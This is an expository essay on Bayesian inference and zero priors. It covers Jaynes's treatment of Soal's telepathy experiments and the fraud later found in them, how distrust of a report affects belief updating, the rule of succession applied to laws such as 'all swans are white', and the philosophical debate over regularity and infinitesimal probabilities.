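The posterior probability of telepathy comes close to 1 only if all the deception hypotheses together had a much lower prior probability than telepathy. Jaynes thought each of them was more probable than telepathy. He suggested there might be a hundred worth considering, and even if each were only as probable as telepathy, the posterior for telepathy would be 1/101.

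The figure of 10¹³⁶ does not appear in that fraction, so another hundred thousand guesses of the same kind would not have changed it. Jaynes conceded that his model was naive because it treats the guesses as independent. After a few hundred trials above chance, anyone would suspect some steady cause and expect the success to continue. He thought a better model would change the numbers but not the conclusion.

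The assumption that deception fits the data as well as telepathy is more open to question. A cheat could have aimed for 22% or 40%, so "some kind of fraud" spreads its probability over many possible scores, and only part of it falls near 25.36%. Jaynes similarly favoured telepathy, though, by choosing its success rate to match the score. If the prior is one in ten billion for telepathy and around one in a thousand for deception, deception could fit the data a thousand times worse and still be far more probable.

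### What Soal had done

Evidence against Soal came slowly, and the first of it concerned his tests of a different subject, Basil Shackleton, from 1941 to 1943. Those tests had convinced the philosopher C. D. Broad, who had earlier worked out the rule of succession for a finite urn. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes the critics' case against them. In 1955 G. R. Price showed that Soal could have cheated with the help of two other participants. C. E. M. Hansel then proposed that the person looking at the cards had been switching them, but Soal showed that this could not explain all the results. In 1960 Soal had to admit publicly that a participant, Gretl Albert, had reported seeing him change ones into fours and fives on the score sheets. Scott and his colleague P. Haskell found statistical traces of such changes in three of the forty sessions, including the one where Albert reported seeing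 them.

Betty Markwick settled the matter in 1978. She found that Soal's supposedly random target digits repeated long runs from earlier sessions, sometimes with extra digits inserted. The inserted digits were nearly always hits.

Evidence of fraud in the tests of Stewart, the subject of Jaynes's calculation, took another forty years to appear. Donald West, who wrote Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, examined the surviving records with Markwick from 2000 onwards, and they published their findings in 2018. (West counts over 33,000 guesses under the usual conditions, where Jaynes has 37,100.) Most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets were altered copies. Some carried crude imitations of witnesses' signatures, and Bateman, shown one of the copies, said his own signature was forged. On the original score sheets, Soal had overwritten many target digits to hide that they were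 not fully random, which did not affect the total score. Markwick also noticed that some of the target digits that produced hits were slightly odd in their ink or alignment, and West could pick them out independently. She suggests that Soal swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions, with guesses chosen to match target digits he had left easy to alter.

The forged copies are much firmer evidence than this reconstruction of how Soal produced the hits, and they are enough to make the scores worthless. The records of four long-distance sessions look genuine, but Stewart posted those guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open before taking them to Bateman.

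Jaynes could cite earlier criticism of Soal, but the findings about Stewart's own records came out fifteen years after his book. His doubts turned out to be right. But Hansel's failure points to a risk in this way of reasoning. When Soal refuted one account of the fraud, the suspicion survived because other accounts were available. A sceptic who replaces every failed accusation with a new one would do the same even if the telepathy were real.

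### Two readers of one report

Suppose two readers both give Stewart's telepathy a prior of one in a million. One gives deception a prior of one in a thousand, while the other, who knows and trusts the experimenters, gives it one in a billion. After reading the report, the first has a credence in telepathy of about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. They applied the same rule to the same data, so the difference comes entirely from their priors for deception.

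Both credences went up in that example, but they can move in opposite directions if a report is too good. Suppose two readers each start with a credence of 0.2 in telepathy. Both think a real telepath would reach such a high score with probability 0.1, a cheat would report it with probability 0.5, and an honest experimenter with no telepath would almost never see it. They also assume that nobody with a real telepath cheats. They disagree only about the probability that the experimenter cheats if there is no telepathy, which the trusting reader puts at 0.01 and the suspicious reader at 0.5.

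For the trusting reader, the report has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 if there is no telepathy, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.005 = 20 and the credence in telepathy rises to 0.83. For the suspicious reader, that probability is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.4 and the credence falls to 0.09.

Jaynes points out that Laplace had noticed this effect in people who tell of miracles. They reduce the belief they hope to inspire, because their listeners suspect error or lying instead. Jaynes met similar disbelief himself when he and G. L. Bretthorst found a way to estimate the frequencies in a signal with a resolution orders of magnitude better than the standard method. At first their colleagues did not believe them. He thought they would have accepted a claimed improvement of 50% at once.

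*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a general formula for readers who don't fully trust a report. They replace its official probability, σ, with the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where τ is their degree of trust and ρ is the probability of the report coming from some other source. With complete trust, τ is 1, and making the report a million times rarer under every hypothesis doesn't change the reader's conclusion, which depends only on the ratios between the hypotheses' probabilities for the report. With less trust, the ρ term doesn't shrink with σ, so it dominates when the report is rare enough. Distrust therefore matters most when an honest report would be very improbable under every hypothesis.

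Lindley's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) holds that people's opinions typically converge as data accumulate. They may not converge when the data are more and more reports from one source that some readers trust and others do not. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, proves that shared evidence can push Bayesians towards opposite extremes on several issues at once, and that the gap can persist. But they cannot diverge in stronger senses that go beyond their credences on each issue taken separately. For instance, the trusting and the suspicious reader both abandon the hypothesis that the experimenter is honest and there is no telepathy.

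### Telling a small prior from a zero

Jaynes remained a sceptic after reading about Stewart's 9,410 hits, and so would someone who gives telepathy a prior of zero. Asking each of them in advance what evidence would change their mind helps to tell them apart.

Jaynes took the method from I. J. Good. You imagine an experiment whose results could come only from the hypothesis or from one alternative, and ask how much evidence would leave you thoroughly unsure which is true. For example, a man might claim that he can always tell which of ten numbers you have written down, with pure chance as the only other possibility. If it would take ten correct guesses in a row to make you that unsure, your prior for his claim is about one in ten billion, or −100 decibels in Jaynes's units. If no number of correct guesses would be enough, your prior is zero. Jaynes thought zero too dogmatic even for the imaginary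 reasoning robot he uses throughout his book.

When there are rival explanations, new evidence must also distinguish between them. More cheese from the same astronauts would be useless, but three test results that were each ten times likelier on a cheese moon than under fraud would make the two explanations equally probable. For telepathy, the obvious test is a trial that somebody else runs, with targets that the original experimenter cannot touch. Gaither Pratt tested Stewart in the United States and found only chance results. K. M. Goldney, who had assisted Soal with Shackleton, organized new tests of Shackleton in 1960 and also found nothing. Stewart had reportedly lost her powers by the time Pratt tested her. That explanation lets believers in telepathy dismiss failed tests, much as the suspicion of fraud lets sceptics dismiss successful ones.

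Evidence that people can examine for themselves can persuade them when reports have not. Jaynes writes that in Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. Then in 1803 stones fell at Laigle in France, leaving fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists could study, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds. More stories might have had little effect, because the doubt was about the people telling them. Jaynes and Bretthorst persuaded their doubters by giving away their computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on data of their choice.

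Asking in advance is not a perfect test, since a person can name some evidence, receive it, and then think of a new rival explanation. Sometimes the new explanation is a good one that had not occurred to them. A credence of 1 is equally hard to diagnose from outside. Scott reports that most parapsychologists eventually accepted that Soal had cheated, but that their belief in extrasensory perception did not visibly weaken, because they cited other experiments. He concludes that their faith is impervious to evidence, but his facts don't establish this, because someone who relies on many experiments can lose the best of them and reasonably remain confident. Scott would have a stronger case if he had asked them beforehand what result would make them give up the belief, and they had been unable to name one.

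## All swans are white: a law that starts at zero

The onlooker who left out prior B chose a prior of zero, as does anyone who rules out telepathy, but a prior can also contain a zero that its owner never chose. Suppose a naturalist who knows nothing about the colour of swans spreads credence evenly over every proportion of white ones, from 0 to 1. If the series of swans has no end, this prior gives "all swans are white" a probability of zero, even though it favours no proportion over another, and no number of white swans can raise that probability.

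### How an even spread excludes the law

A thought experiment of Thomas Bayes's shows why without any calculus. As Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, describes it, someone throws a ball onto a table, marks where it stops, and then throws more balls in the same way. A later ball counts as a success if it stops to the right of the first. Let each success stand for a white swan. After m + n further throws there are m + n + 1 resting points, and the first ball's is equally likely to be any of them, counting from the left. All the later throws are successes only if the first ball is leftmost, which has probability 1/(m + n + 1). By the same reasoning, the first m throws are all successes with probability 1/(m + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the probability that the next n swans are white after m white ones:

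(m + 1) / (m + n + 1).

When n = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After ten white swans, the probability that the next is white is 11/12, but the probability that the next eleven are all white is 1/2, and for the next thousand it is about 1%. For any m, the probability falls towards zero as n grows. A law covering unlimited swans implies that the next n are white for every n, so its probability cannot exceed any of these values and must be zero. Setting m to 0 shows that it was also zero before the first sighting.

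In other respects the naturalist learns well. After a thousand swans, all white, the naturalist's credence that more than 99% of swans are white is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰¹, or about 0.99996. A proportion of 1 is in the support of the prior, and credence concentrates near it as white swans accumulate, but the credence that the proportion is exactly 1 stays at zero.

Some early users of the rule accepted this. According to Zabell, Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay, and Laplace, in his first paper on the subject, both argued that no run of successes is long enough to justify expecting success for ever. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated in 1847 that if a hundred cases agree and a thousand remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. De Morgan found this "at variance with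 all our notions", but thought it correct for someone who knows only the hundred cases. He argued that people trust laws more than that because they have already seen so much of nature behave regularly.

### Broad's crows and Carnap's engineer

In practice there are only finitely many swans, so the probability that all of them are white need not be zero, but it can still be very small. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, applied his finite version of Laplace's rule to crows. If there are N crows in all and the m observed so far are all black, the probability that all crows are black is (m + 1)/(N + 1). If N is a million, counting past and future birds, and someone has seen a thousand, this probability is about 0.001.

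Broad thought even this too generous, because nobody samples birds fairly from all of space and time. Suppose there are 2,000 swans. The naturalist has seen 1,000 of them, all white, and the rest live on a continent no observer has reached. If the swans seen were a fair sample of the 2,000, the law would have a probability of 1,001/2,001, or about a half. If they carry no information about the unseen continent, the probability is 1/1,001. Broad's own example was the law that all swans are white, which failed in Australia.

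Broad allowed that a large, fair sample could support predictions about the next few cases. Two years later, in *The Relation between Induction and Probability* (1920), he concluded more pessimistically that the usual assumptions justify neither strong belief in a law nor predictions about the next few cases, unless we add an assumption about nature.

Carnap's preferred measure matches the uniform prior when only one property varies, so it also gives laws a probability of zero in an endless world. Carnap accepted this, but he argued in *On Inductive Logic*, and more fully in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*, that prediction does not need laws. An engineer who relies on a law of physics wants to know whether a particular bridge will stand, not whether the law holds in distant galaxies. Carnap therefore rated a law by the probability that its next instance will conform to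 it. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* also concentrates on the next case, because such inferences seem easier to justify than inferences to a law. It adds that Carnap later withdrew his support for the measure.

For a single swan the reply is adequate, since a thousand white ones give the next a probability of 0.999 of being white. It works less well over many cases, as for an engineer with many bridges to build, because the probability that the next 1,001 swans are all white is only 1/2. Carnap's rating can also stay high when the law is known to be false. After 999 white swans and one black, the next is white with probability 1,000/1,002. Popper pressed this objection with a law that fails in every second case, which would still score about 1/2. The rating is a good measure of how well a law works as a rule of thumb, but not of whether it is true.

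### Half the prior on the law

The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys answered Broad in their 1919 paper *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*. They argued that an even spread of probability rarely matches what people know. Similar things tend to occur together, so a bag of balls is more likely to be all white or to have no white than to hold any particular mixture. They thought that people who say all crows are black usually mean nearly all of them, since albinos are well known. But they agreed with Broad that a law without exceptions could not get a reasonable probability from experience alone and required "some further datum".

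Evidence can raise the probability of the law if its prior is positive. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit this idea to Wrinch and Jeffreys, who developed it in their 1919 paper and two sequels. Etz and Wagenmakers credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with proposing in 1932 a prior that combines a point mass with a continuous distribution.

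Suppose the naturalist puts half the prior on the law and spreads the other half evenly over the possible proportions of white swans. A run of m white swans has likelihood 1 under the law and 1/(m + 1) under the even spread. The odds on the law become m + 1 to 1, so its probability is (m + 1)/(m + 2), or 11/12 after ten swans. The next swan can be black only if the law is false, which has probability 1/(m + 2). In that case, the chance that it is black is also 1/(m + 2), so the overall chance of a black swan is 1/(m + 2)².

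| White swans seen | Law (half on law) | Next 1,000 all white (even spread) | Next 1,000 all white (half on law) | Next one black (even spread) | Next one black (half on law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 100 | 101/102 | 0.09 | 0.991 | 1/102 | 1/10,404 |
| 1,000 | 1,001/1,002 | 0.50 | 0.9995 | 1/1,002 | 1/1,004,004 |

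With the point mass, the probability that all swans are white is 11/12, which under the even spread was the probability that the next swan would be white.

The size of the point mass matters much more here than it did for the moon of green cheese. Each cheese sample multiplied the odds by ten. The hundredth white swan multiplies the odds on the law by only 1.01, because by then someone who thinks the proportion of white swans is unknown also expects the next one to be white. If the law starts with a probability of one in a million, it takes about a million white swans to bring it to even odds, whereas the cheese hypothesis took six samples.

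Costa objects that the size of the point mass is arbitrary and that no data can supply it, so adding one only moves the problem of induction. That is true, but leaving the point mass out is no more neutral, because, as Zabell points out, a naturalist who leaves it out is certain in advance that the law is false.

Following Carnap and forecasting one swan at a time doesn't avoid the choice, because a complete set of forecasts already gives the law a probability. The probability of an endless run of white swans is the product of the successive forecasts. Under the even spread, these are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product shrinks to zero. With half the prior on the law, they are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product shrinks towards 1/2, the prior on the law, but never falls below it. Provided no single forecast is zero, the product stays positive exactly when the successive chances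 of a non-white swan add up to a finite total.

### The first black swan

Suppose a black swan appears after a hundred white ones. Conditionalizing on it reduces the law's probability to zero and moves all the probability to the even spread. From then on, a naturalist who gave the law a prior of one half makes the same forecasts as one who gave it zero. Both put the chance that the next swan is black at 2/103.

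Before the black swan appeared, the point mass had lowered the forecast chance of a black one from 1/102 to 1/10,404. This does harm if one swan in a hundred is really black, because the lower forecast is then about a hundred times too low, and a run of a hundred white swans would still happen more than a third of the time. But if one swan in a million is black, 1/10,404 is much the better forecast, even though the law is still false.

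The total loss from the point mass has a fixed limit, which we can find by comparing the probabilities that the two priors gave the whole record. The prior with the point mass gave the hundred white swans a probability 51 times higher than the even spread did, then gave the black swan a probability 102 times lower. Altogether it gave the record exactly half the probability, and that ratio would have been the same no matter when the black swan arrived.

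A larger point mass costs more. If the prior on the law is q, the chance of a black swan after m white ones is

(1 − q) / [(m + 2)(mq + 1)].

With a prior probability q of 0.999999 for the law, a hundred white swans bring the chance that the next swan isn't white down to about one in ten billion. One undoubted black swan would still refute the law, and the naturalist could go on learning. If q is 1, the formula gives zero, so after a black swan Bayes' rule would give 0/0 and the naturalist could not update. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that Haldane's printed formula had 1 in place of 1 − q, so it allowed exceptions even for someone certain of the law. They attributed this to a typographical error.

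### Laws about several colours

If swans can also be grey, the black swan still leaves open the law that all swans are white or black. Spreading probability evenly over the proportions of the three colours also gives this law a probability of zero. Carnap's methods have the same defect. They assume that the forecast for a colour depends only on how many swans have been seen and how many had that colour.

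In the 1960s and 1970s Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers also let the forecast depend on how many colours had turned up so far. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that this makes the prior a mixture, with a point mass on each law that allows only one colour, a continuous spread over the proportions for each pair of colours, and so on up to all the colours together.

If swans can be white, black or grey, such a mixture could give a third of the prior to there being one colour of swan, a third to two and a third to three. It could then split each third evenly among the possible sets of colours, and spread each set's share evenly over the possible proportions. After ten white swans, "all swans are white" has a probability of 22/27. If the eleventh is black, that probability falls to zero, but "all swans are white or black" still has a probability of 13/19. This second probability rises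 with every further white or black swan, and falls to zero if a grey one appears.

In Hintikka's system, an adjustable number, α, controls the prior probability of laws, which approaches Carnap's zero as α approaches infinity. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, instead corrects Carnap's inductive method as the evidence comes in, and shows that an endless stream of uniform evidence can then keep a positive probability. Laws can therefore have positive probabilities without contradiction, but these systems do not settle how large those probabilities should be.

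### Popper's argument that the zero is right

Karl Popper argued in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a law must have probability zero in an infinite universe. He treated "all swans are white" as an endless conjunction of claims that this swan is white, that one is white, and so on. He held that before any evidence we should treat these claims as independent, because any connection between them would be an arbitrary assumption about nature. If each claim has the same probability below 1, the probability that all of them are true is zero.

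The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on independence, a strong assumption that kept the onlooker with prior C from learning. Popper could accept that consequence because he rejected induction altogether, but someone who thinks white swans are evidence about other swans has no reason to. Without independence, the forecasts can rise fast enough for their product to stay positive, as they do when half the prior is on the law.

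Popper also argued that science should look for theories with a lot of content, and that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. A law about all swans does have more content than a prediction about ten of them, so it cannot be more probable, but that is no reason to give it a probability of zero. Broad (1944) later stated that favourable instances raise a law's probability only if that probability starts above zero and the next instance was not already certain to conform.

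### Possibility instead of probability

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) takes up Popper's case against Bayesian induction and proposes a method that needs no prior. One of its objections is that evidence cannot change the ranking of two hypotheses that predict it equally well. Suppose one hypothesis makes all swans white, and another makes them white in Raleigh, North Carolina, and black everywhere else. Seeing white swans in Raleigh leaves the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities the same as in the prior. (Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue" is similar, but uses times instead of places.) Popper called this result "shattering", but it seems right, because both hypotheses predict white swans in Raleigh. Sightings elsewhere could decide between them.

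The paper also revives an argument that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. They split a hypothesis h, given evidence x, into "h or x", which follows from the evidence, and "h or not x", which they take to be the part that goes beyond the evidence. They proved that the evidence lowers the probability of the second part. For example, if the law has a prior of 1/2, the probability of "all swans are white, or one of the first ten is not" falls from 21/22 to 11/12 once the first ten turn out to be white. Popper and Miller concluded that no probabilistic support is inductive.

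The paper acknowledges that several critics, including I. J. Good and Richard Jeffrey, rejected the argument. The swan example also counts against Popper and Miller's reading of their theorem, because the same ten sightings raise the probability that the eleventh swan is white from 3/4 to 143/144, even though nothing about the eleventh follows deductively from the first ten.

The paper's third objection is that supposedly uninformative priors disagree. After m white swans, a prior that Jeffreys recommended gives the next swan a probability of (m + 1/2)/(m + 1) of being white, which is higher than Laplace's figure. The difference is small after a few swans, and both priors give the law that all swans are white a probability of zero.

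The new method calculates a "possibility" for each proportion of white swans instead of using a prior. It assumes that proportion and adds up the probabilities of all results that fit it no better than the actual result does. This sum is a p-value. The possibility of a broader hypothesis is the highest possibility among the proportions it includes, and its support is 1 minus the possibility of its denial. The method guarantees that, whatever the true proportion is, a true hypothesis receives a possibility of 5% or less in at most 5% of samples, and the same holds for every other level. Bayesian priors do not generally provide this guarantee.

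After ten white swans out of ten, the 95% confidence range for the proportion of white swans is 0.733 to 1. The statement "at most 90% are white" has a possibility of about 0.42, so its opposite, "more than 90% are white", has support of about 0.58. A uniform prior gives that second statement a probability of 0.69. The method's forecast for the next swan is the number with the smallest worst-case expected error, which usually lies between Laplace's forecast and the one from Jeffreys's prior.

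The law gets a possibility of 1, because ten white swans fit it perfectly. Its denial also gets 1, because proportions of white swans just below 1 fit too, so the law's support is zero. These values are the same before anyone sees a swan and after any number of white ones. A single black swan reduces the law's possibility to zero. This agrees with Popper's view that observations can refute laws but never support them, so it is little use to a naturalist who wants to count white swans as evidence for the law.

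The method does not settle the Raleigh puzzle either, because both hypotheses predict the sightings and remain fully possible. Its calculations also assume that each swan is an independent draw with the same chance of being white, and observing ten white swans cannot establish that assumption.

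## A dart and an endless run of heads: can every possibility get a positive prior?

A point mass on "all swans are white" removes one zero from the naturalist's prior but leaves a zero on every other exact proportion, such as "exactly 99% of swans are white". The naturalist could add more point masses, but philosophers dispute whether anyone could, or should, add enough to remove every zero. The disputed norm is regularity, which permits a credence of zero only in what is impossible. Cromwell's rule is much the same. The axioms of probability don't require regularity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the questions that divide Bayesians.

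Some regularists take "impossible" to mean logically contradictory. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) uses it to mean false in every possibility the person has left open.

### Bets that can lose but cannot win

In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended regularity with an argument about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of zero that the moon is made of cheese. If a credence is the fair price of a bet that pays £1, this person should be willing to give away a bet that pays £1 if the moon is made of cheese. They might lose £1 and cannot gain anything. Philosophers call credences strictly coherent if they obey the probability axioms and never permit such a bet.

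The argument also applies to people who never consciously gave anything a zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* describes someone who is exactly as confident that tomorrow will be rainy as that it will be rainy and hot. These equal credences imply a credence of zero in a rainy, cool day, even if the person never thought about one. Say both credences are 0.5. This person will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. The two bets cancel out unless the day is rainy and cool, when the person loses £10.

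The usual betting argument for the probability axioms, known as a Dutch book, relies on a certain loss. Here the loss is only possible, and Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, adds that the seller gives it no chance of happening. That reply isn't quite enough, since a sensible person would still turn the bet down. Easwaran gives a better reply: when the price of a bet exactly equals its expected payoff, expected value favours neither taking nor refusing it, and the person can break the tie by noticing that one choice might lose and cannot win. Turning down the bet therefore doesn't require a positive credence in cheese. The Dutch book argument for the axioms still works if people break ties this way, because the loss remains certain even when each price moves a tiny amount in the bettor's favour.

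### A refusal to learn

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, both writing in 1980, objected to priors of zero because they interfere with learning. Lewis wrote that someone who starts with one "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". He also thought a person should be able to conditionalize on anything possible, but the usual formula divides by zero if the evidence had probability zero.

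A related worry is that zeros make it hard to tell the very improbable from the impossible. Wenmackers (2024) points out that models with an infinitely long possible future typically give that future a prior of zero, even though it could happen.

These are good reasons to give a prior of one in a million to the moon being made of green cheese, since nothing prevents us from doing so. They are weaker when there are so many possibilities that some must get a prior of zero.

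### Too many places to land

In any set of outcomes that exclude one another, at most one can have a probability above 1/2, and at most two can have a probability above 1/3. In general, fewer than n can have a probability above 1/n, because the probabilities of n such outcomes would add up to more than 1. Every positive probability, however small, is above 1/n for some n. We can therefore list all the outcomes with positive probability by writing down those above 1/2, then any new ones above 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. Each step adds finitely many, so every such outcome has a numbered place on the list.

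Every possibility on an endless list can have a positive probability, as when tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, contains every point on a line. If an ideally sharp dart can land anywhere on a line, at most a listable set of points can have positive probabilities, and all the others must have probability zero. The same is true of endless sequences of heads and tails, which are also too numerous to list. Earman concludes that regularity, the requirement that every possibility have a positive probability, violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", at least while probabilities are ordinary real numbers.

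If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the board, each point has probability zero. Easwaran considers the vertical line through the middle of the board. The line lies inside a strip 1/n as wide as the board, which has probability 1/n, so the line's probability is below 1/n for every n. The only non-negative real number that small is zero. The same reasoning applies to a physical constant if a scientist can keep dividing the range of its possible values into more equally credible intervals.

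### Infinitesimals and Williamson's coin

Lewis and Skyrms proposed to solve this problem with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed number systems, called the hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals and follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used them in 1969 to give every point between 0 and 1 the same positive infinitesimal probability. The probability of any ordinary interval then differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal.

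Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that not every possibility can have a positive probability, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. The tosses are independent, and the first lands heads with probability 1/2, so x = y/2.
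2. The series that begins with the second toss is just like the whole series, except that it starts a second later, so x = y.
3. It follows that x = x/2. Zero is the only number that equals half of itself, among the hyperreals as among the reals, so x = 0.

To support step 2, Williamson added another fair coin, first tossed at the same moment as the original coin's second toss. The new coin's probability of landing heads every time should be x, because the starting time of a series makes no difference. It should also be y, because from then on the two coins are tossed at the same times.

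Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects step 2. "All heads" corresponds to one sequence, HHHH…, and "all heads after the first" corresponds to two, HHHH… and THHH…. If each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, y is twice x, as step 1 requires. A set of one sequence cannot have the same structure as a set of two, so Howson sees no reason to make their probabilities equal. In *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument* (2019), he also rejects a version of the argument that shifts a whole sequence by one place.

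Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers instead think Williamson mistook an equality between two models for an equality within one. In one model, toss 1 is the original first toss, and in the other it is the original second toss. "All heads from toss 1 onwards" has the same probability in both models, but describes a different event in each.

Parker answers in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability* that both replies miss the reason for step 2. Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. The two runs of heads involve the same kind of coin, tossed in the same way at the same intervals. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and if those laws and the local circumstances fix the chance of an event, the two runs have the same chance. Any single accurate model must then give them the same probability. Parker extends this argument from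 physical chances to credences through Lewis's principle that credences should follow known chances.

Parker is right about what Williamson meant, but Howson is also right that giving the sequences infinitesimal probabilities involves no contradiction. Anyone who does so has to give up the principle that starting a second later makes no difference. Howson accepts this, but Parker thinks it is too much to give up. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber, who defends regularity, gives up the principle by denying that laws and local circumstances determine chances.

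Parker's other example uses a single dart throw instead of an endless experiment. Starting from one point on a circle, we mark another point one radian further round, and continue for ever. No point repeats, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the set by one radian moves each point to the next, which gives the same set without its starting point. If a dart is equally likely to hit a set and its rotated copy, the starting point must have probability zero. A regularist therefore has to say that no dart throw could be perfectly symmetrical. Parker admits that nobody has yet given an uncontroversial real example of such a throw.

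Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, argues that regularity also conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. On that theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A conflict can arise, for example, if an infinitely good outcome is possible whatever someone does. If they give every act a positive real credence of leading to that outcome, every act has infinite expected utility, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one over another.

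In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek notes that probabilities of zero also cause problems, including for expected utility theory and the usual formula for independence. Two propositions are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, so a proposition with probability zero counts as independent of itself. Expected utility also gives no reason to keep the bet on cheese rather than give it away, because both choices have an expected value of zero. Expected utility theory needs some supplement whether or not people are regular.

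### An infinitesimal prior is stubborn too

Even if infinitesimal credences are consistent, they don't solve the problem about learning. Suppose someone gives an infinitesimal prior to the moon being made of cheese, and each sample multiplies the odds by ten, as before. After six samples the odds are a million times higher, but a million times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal. The same is true after any finite number of samples, so Lindley's army of astronauts would fail to convince this person, just as they would fail to convince someone whose prior was zero.

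Easwaran gives the general reason, which is that the posterior P(H | E) can never exceed P(H)/P(E). If P(H) is infinitesimal and P(E) is an ordinary positive number, the posterior is infinitesimal too. Only evidence that had an infinitesimal probability can raise such a hypothesis to an ordinary credence. If it is a fault that ordinary evidence cannot raise a prior of zero to an ordinary credence, infinitesimal priors share that fault.

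It is also unclear which infinitesimal to use. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, describes the complaint that the choice is arbitrary because nobody can specify one particular system of hyperreals. Easwaran goes further and argues that physical creatures cannot have hyperreal credences in ordinary propositions. He assumes that credences depend on physical facts, that real numbers can describe those facts completely, and that the dependence is simple enough for standard set theory to establish without the axiom of choice. Someone could reject any of these assumptions, but they would need a reason other than wanting to keep regularity.

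Earman's main objection is that conditionalizing removes regularity. Once someone conditionalizes on "the ball is red", every possibility in which it is white has probability zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. If rationality requires regularity, a single correct use of Bayes' rule makes a rational person irrational. Regularists could apply the requirement only to the first prior, but then they have to explain why later zeros are acceptable.

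One way to keep every credence positive is never to learn anything with certainty. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. If a glimpse in poor light raises someone's credence that the ball is red to 0.9, the new credence in H is

0.9 × P(H | red) + 0.1 × P(H | white).

If all the old credences were positive, so are the new ones. Earman thinks it a virtue to allow for uncertain evidence, but self-serving to insist that evidence be uncertain just to protect one's priors. Someone who thinks every observation really is uncertain has a better case, though Earman points out that this claim needs an argument. Jeffrey's rule also cannot give a positive probability to a possibility that already has probability zero, because it needs the credences conditional on that possibility, which the usual formula leaves undefined.

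### Starting from conditional probability

Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi removed the division by zero in another way. They treated conditional probability as the basic notion and defined the ordinary probability of A as its probability given everything that is possible. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives the central rule:

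P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

When C adds no information, this reduces to P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). If P(B) is positive, we can divide by it and recover the usual formula. If P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(A | B) is, so we can choose P(A | B) separately without contradiction.

For example, two points marked on the dartboard each have probability zero of being hit, but someone can still have a credence of 1/2 that the dart hit the left one, given that it hit one of the two. If they then learn that it did hit one of them, their credence in the left point rises from 0 to 1/2. The zero can rise only because the evidence also had probability zero. If the evidence had a positive probability, the earlier proof would still apply and the zero would stay.

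Conditional probabilities can also distinguish possible events from impossible ones when both have probability zero. Easwaran suggests comparing two propositions by supposing that at least one of them is true. Given that either the dart hit this point or 2 + 2 = 5, the probability that the dart hit this point is 1, so that proposition ranks above the contradiction.

Thong found a limit to this suggestion. If every possible point deserves some confidence, then in a fair draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, excluding 0.2 itself, deserves slightly less confidence than the full interval from 0.8 to 0.9. But given that the number fell in one of the two, each has probability 1/2, so the comparison shows no difference. Thong allows that Easwaran could keep the rule as a partial ranking that leaves some pairs undecided, which is enough to distinguish a possibility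 from a contradiction.

Earman denies that Popper's and Rényi's method gives a satisfactory account of learning. Many different sets of conditional probabilities agree with the same ordinary prior, and the method doesn't determine which to use. After one update, the person again has probabilities of zero and again lacks conditional probabilities for some of what might come next. Earman considers it empty advice to pick a new set each time.

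The second complaint is only partly fair. Suppose someone learns F and then G. If F and G can both be true, the original conditional probabilities already include the answer, P(A | F and G), even if G had probability zero after F. They fail only if G contradicts F, which means the person was wrong to be certain of F. No set of conditional probabilities can then determine which of the two to give up. As for the first complaint, the conditional probabilities are part of the person's prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't choose an ordinary prior either.

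### A zero on a point and a zero on an interval

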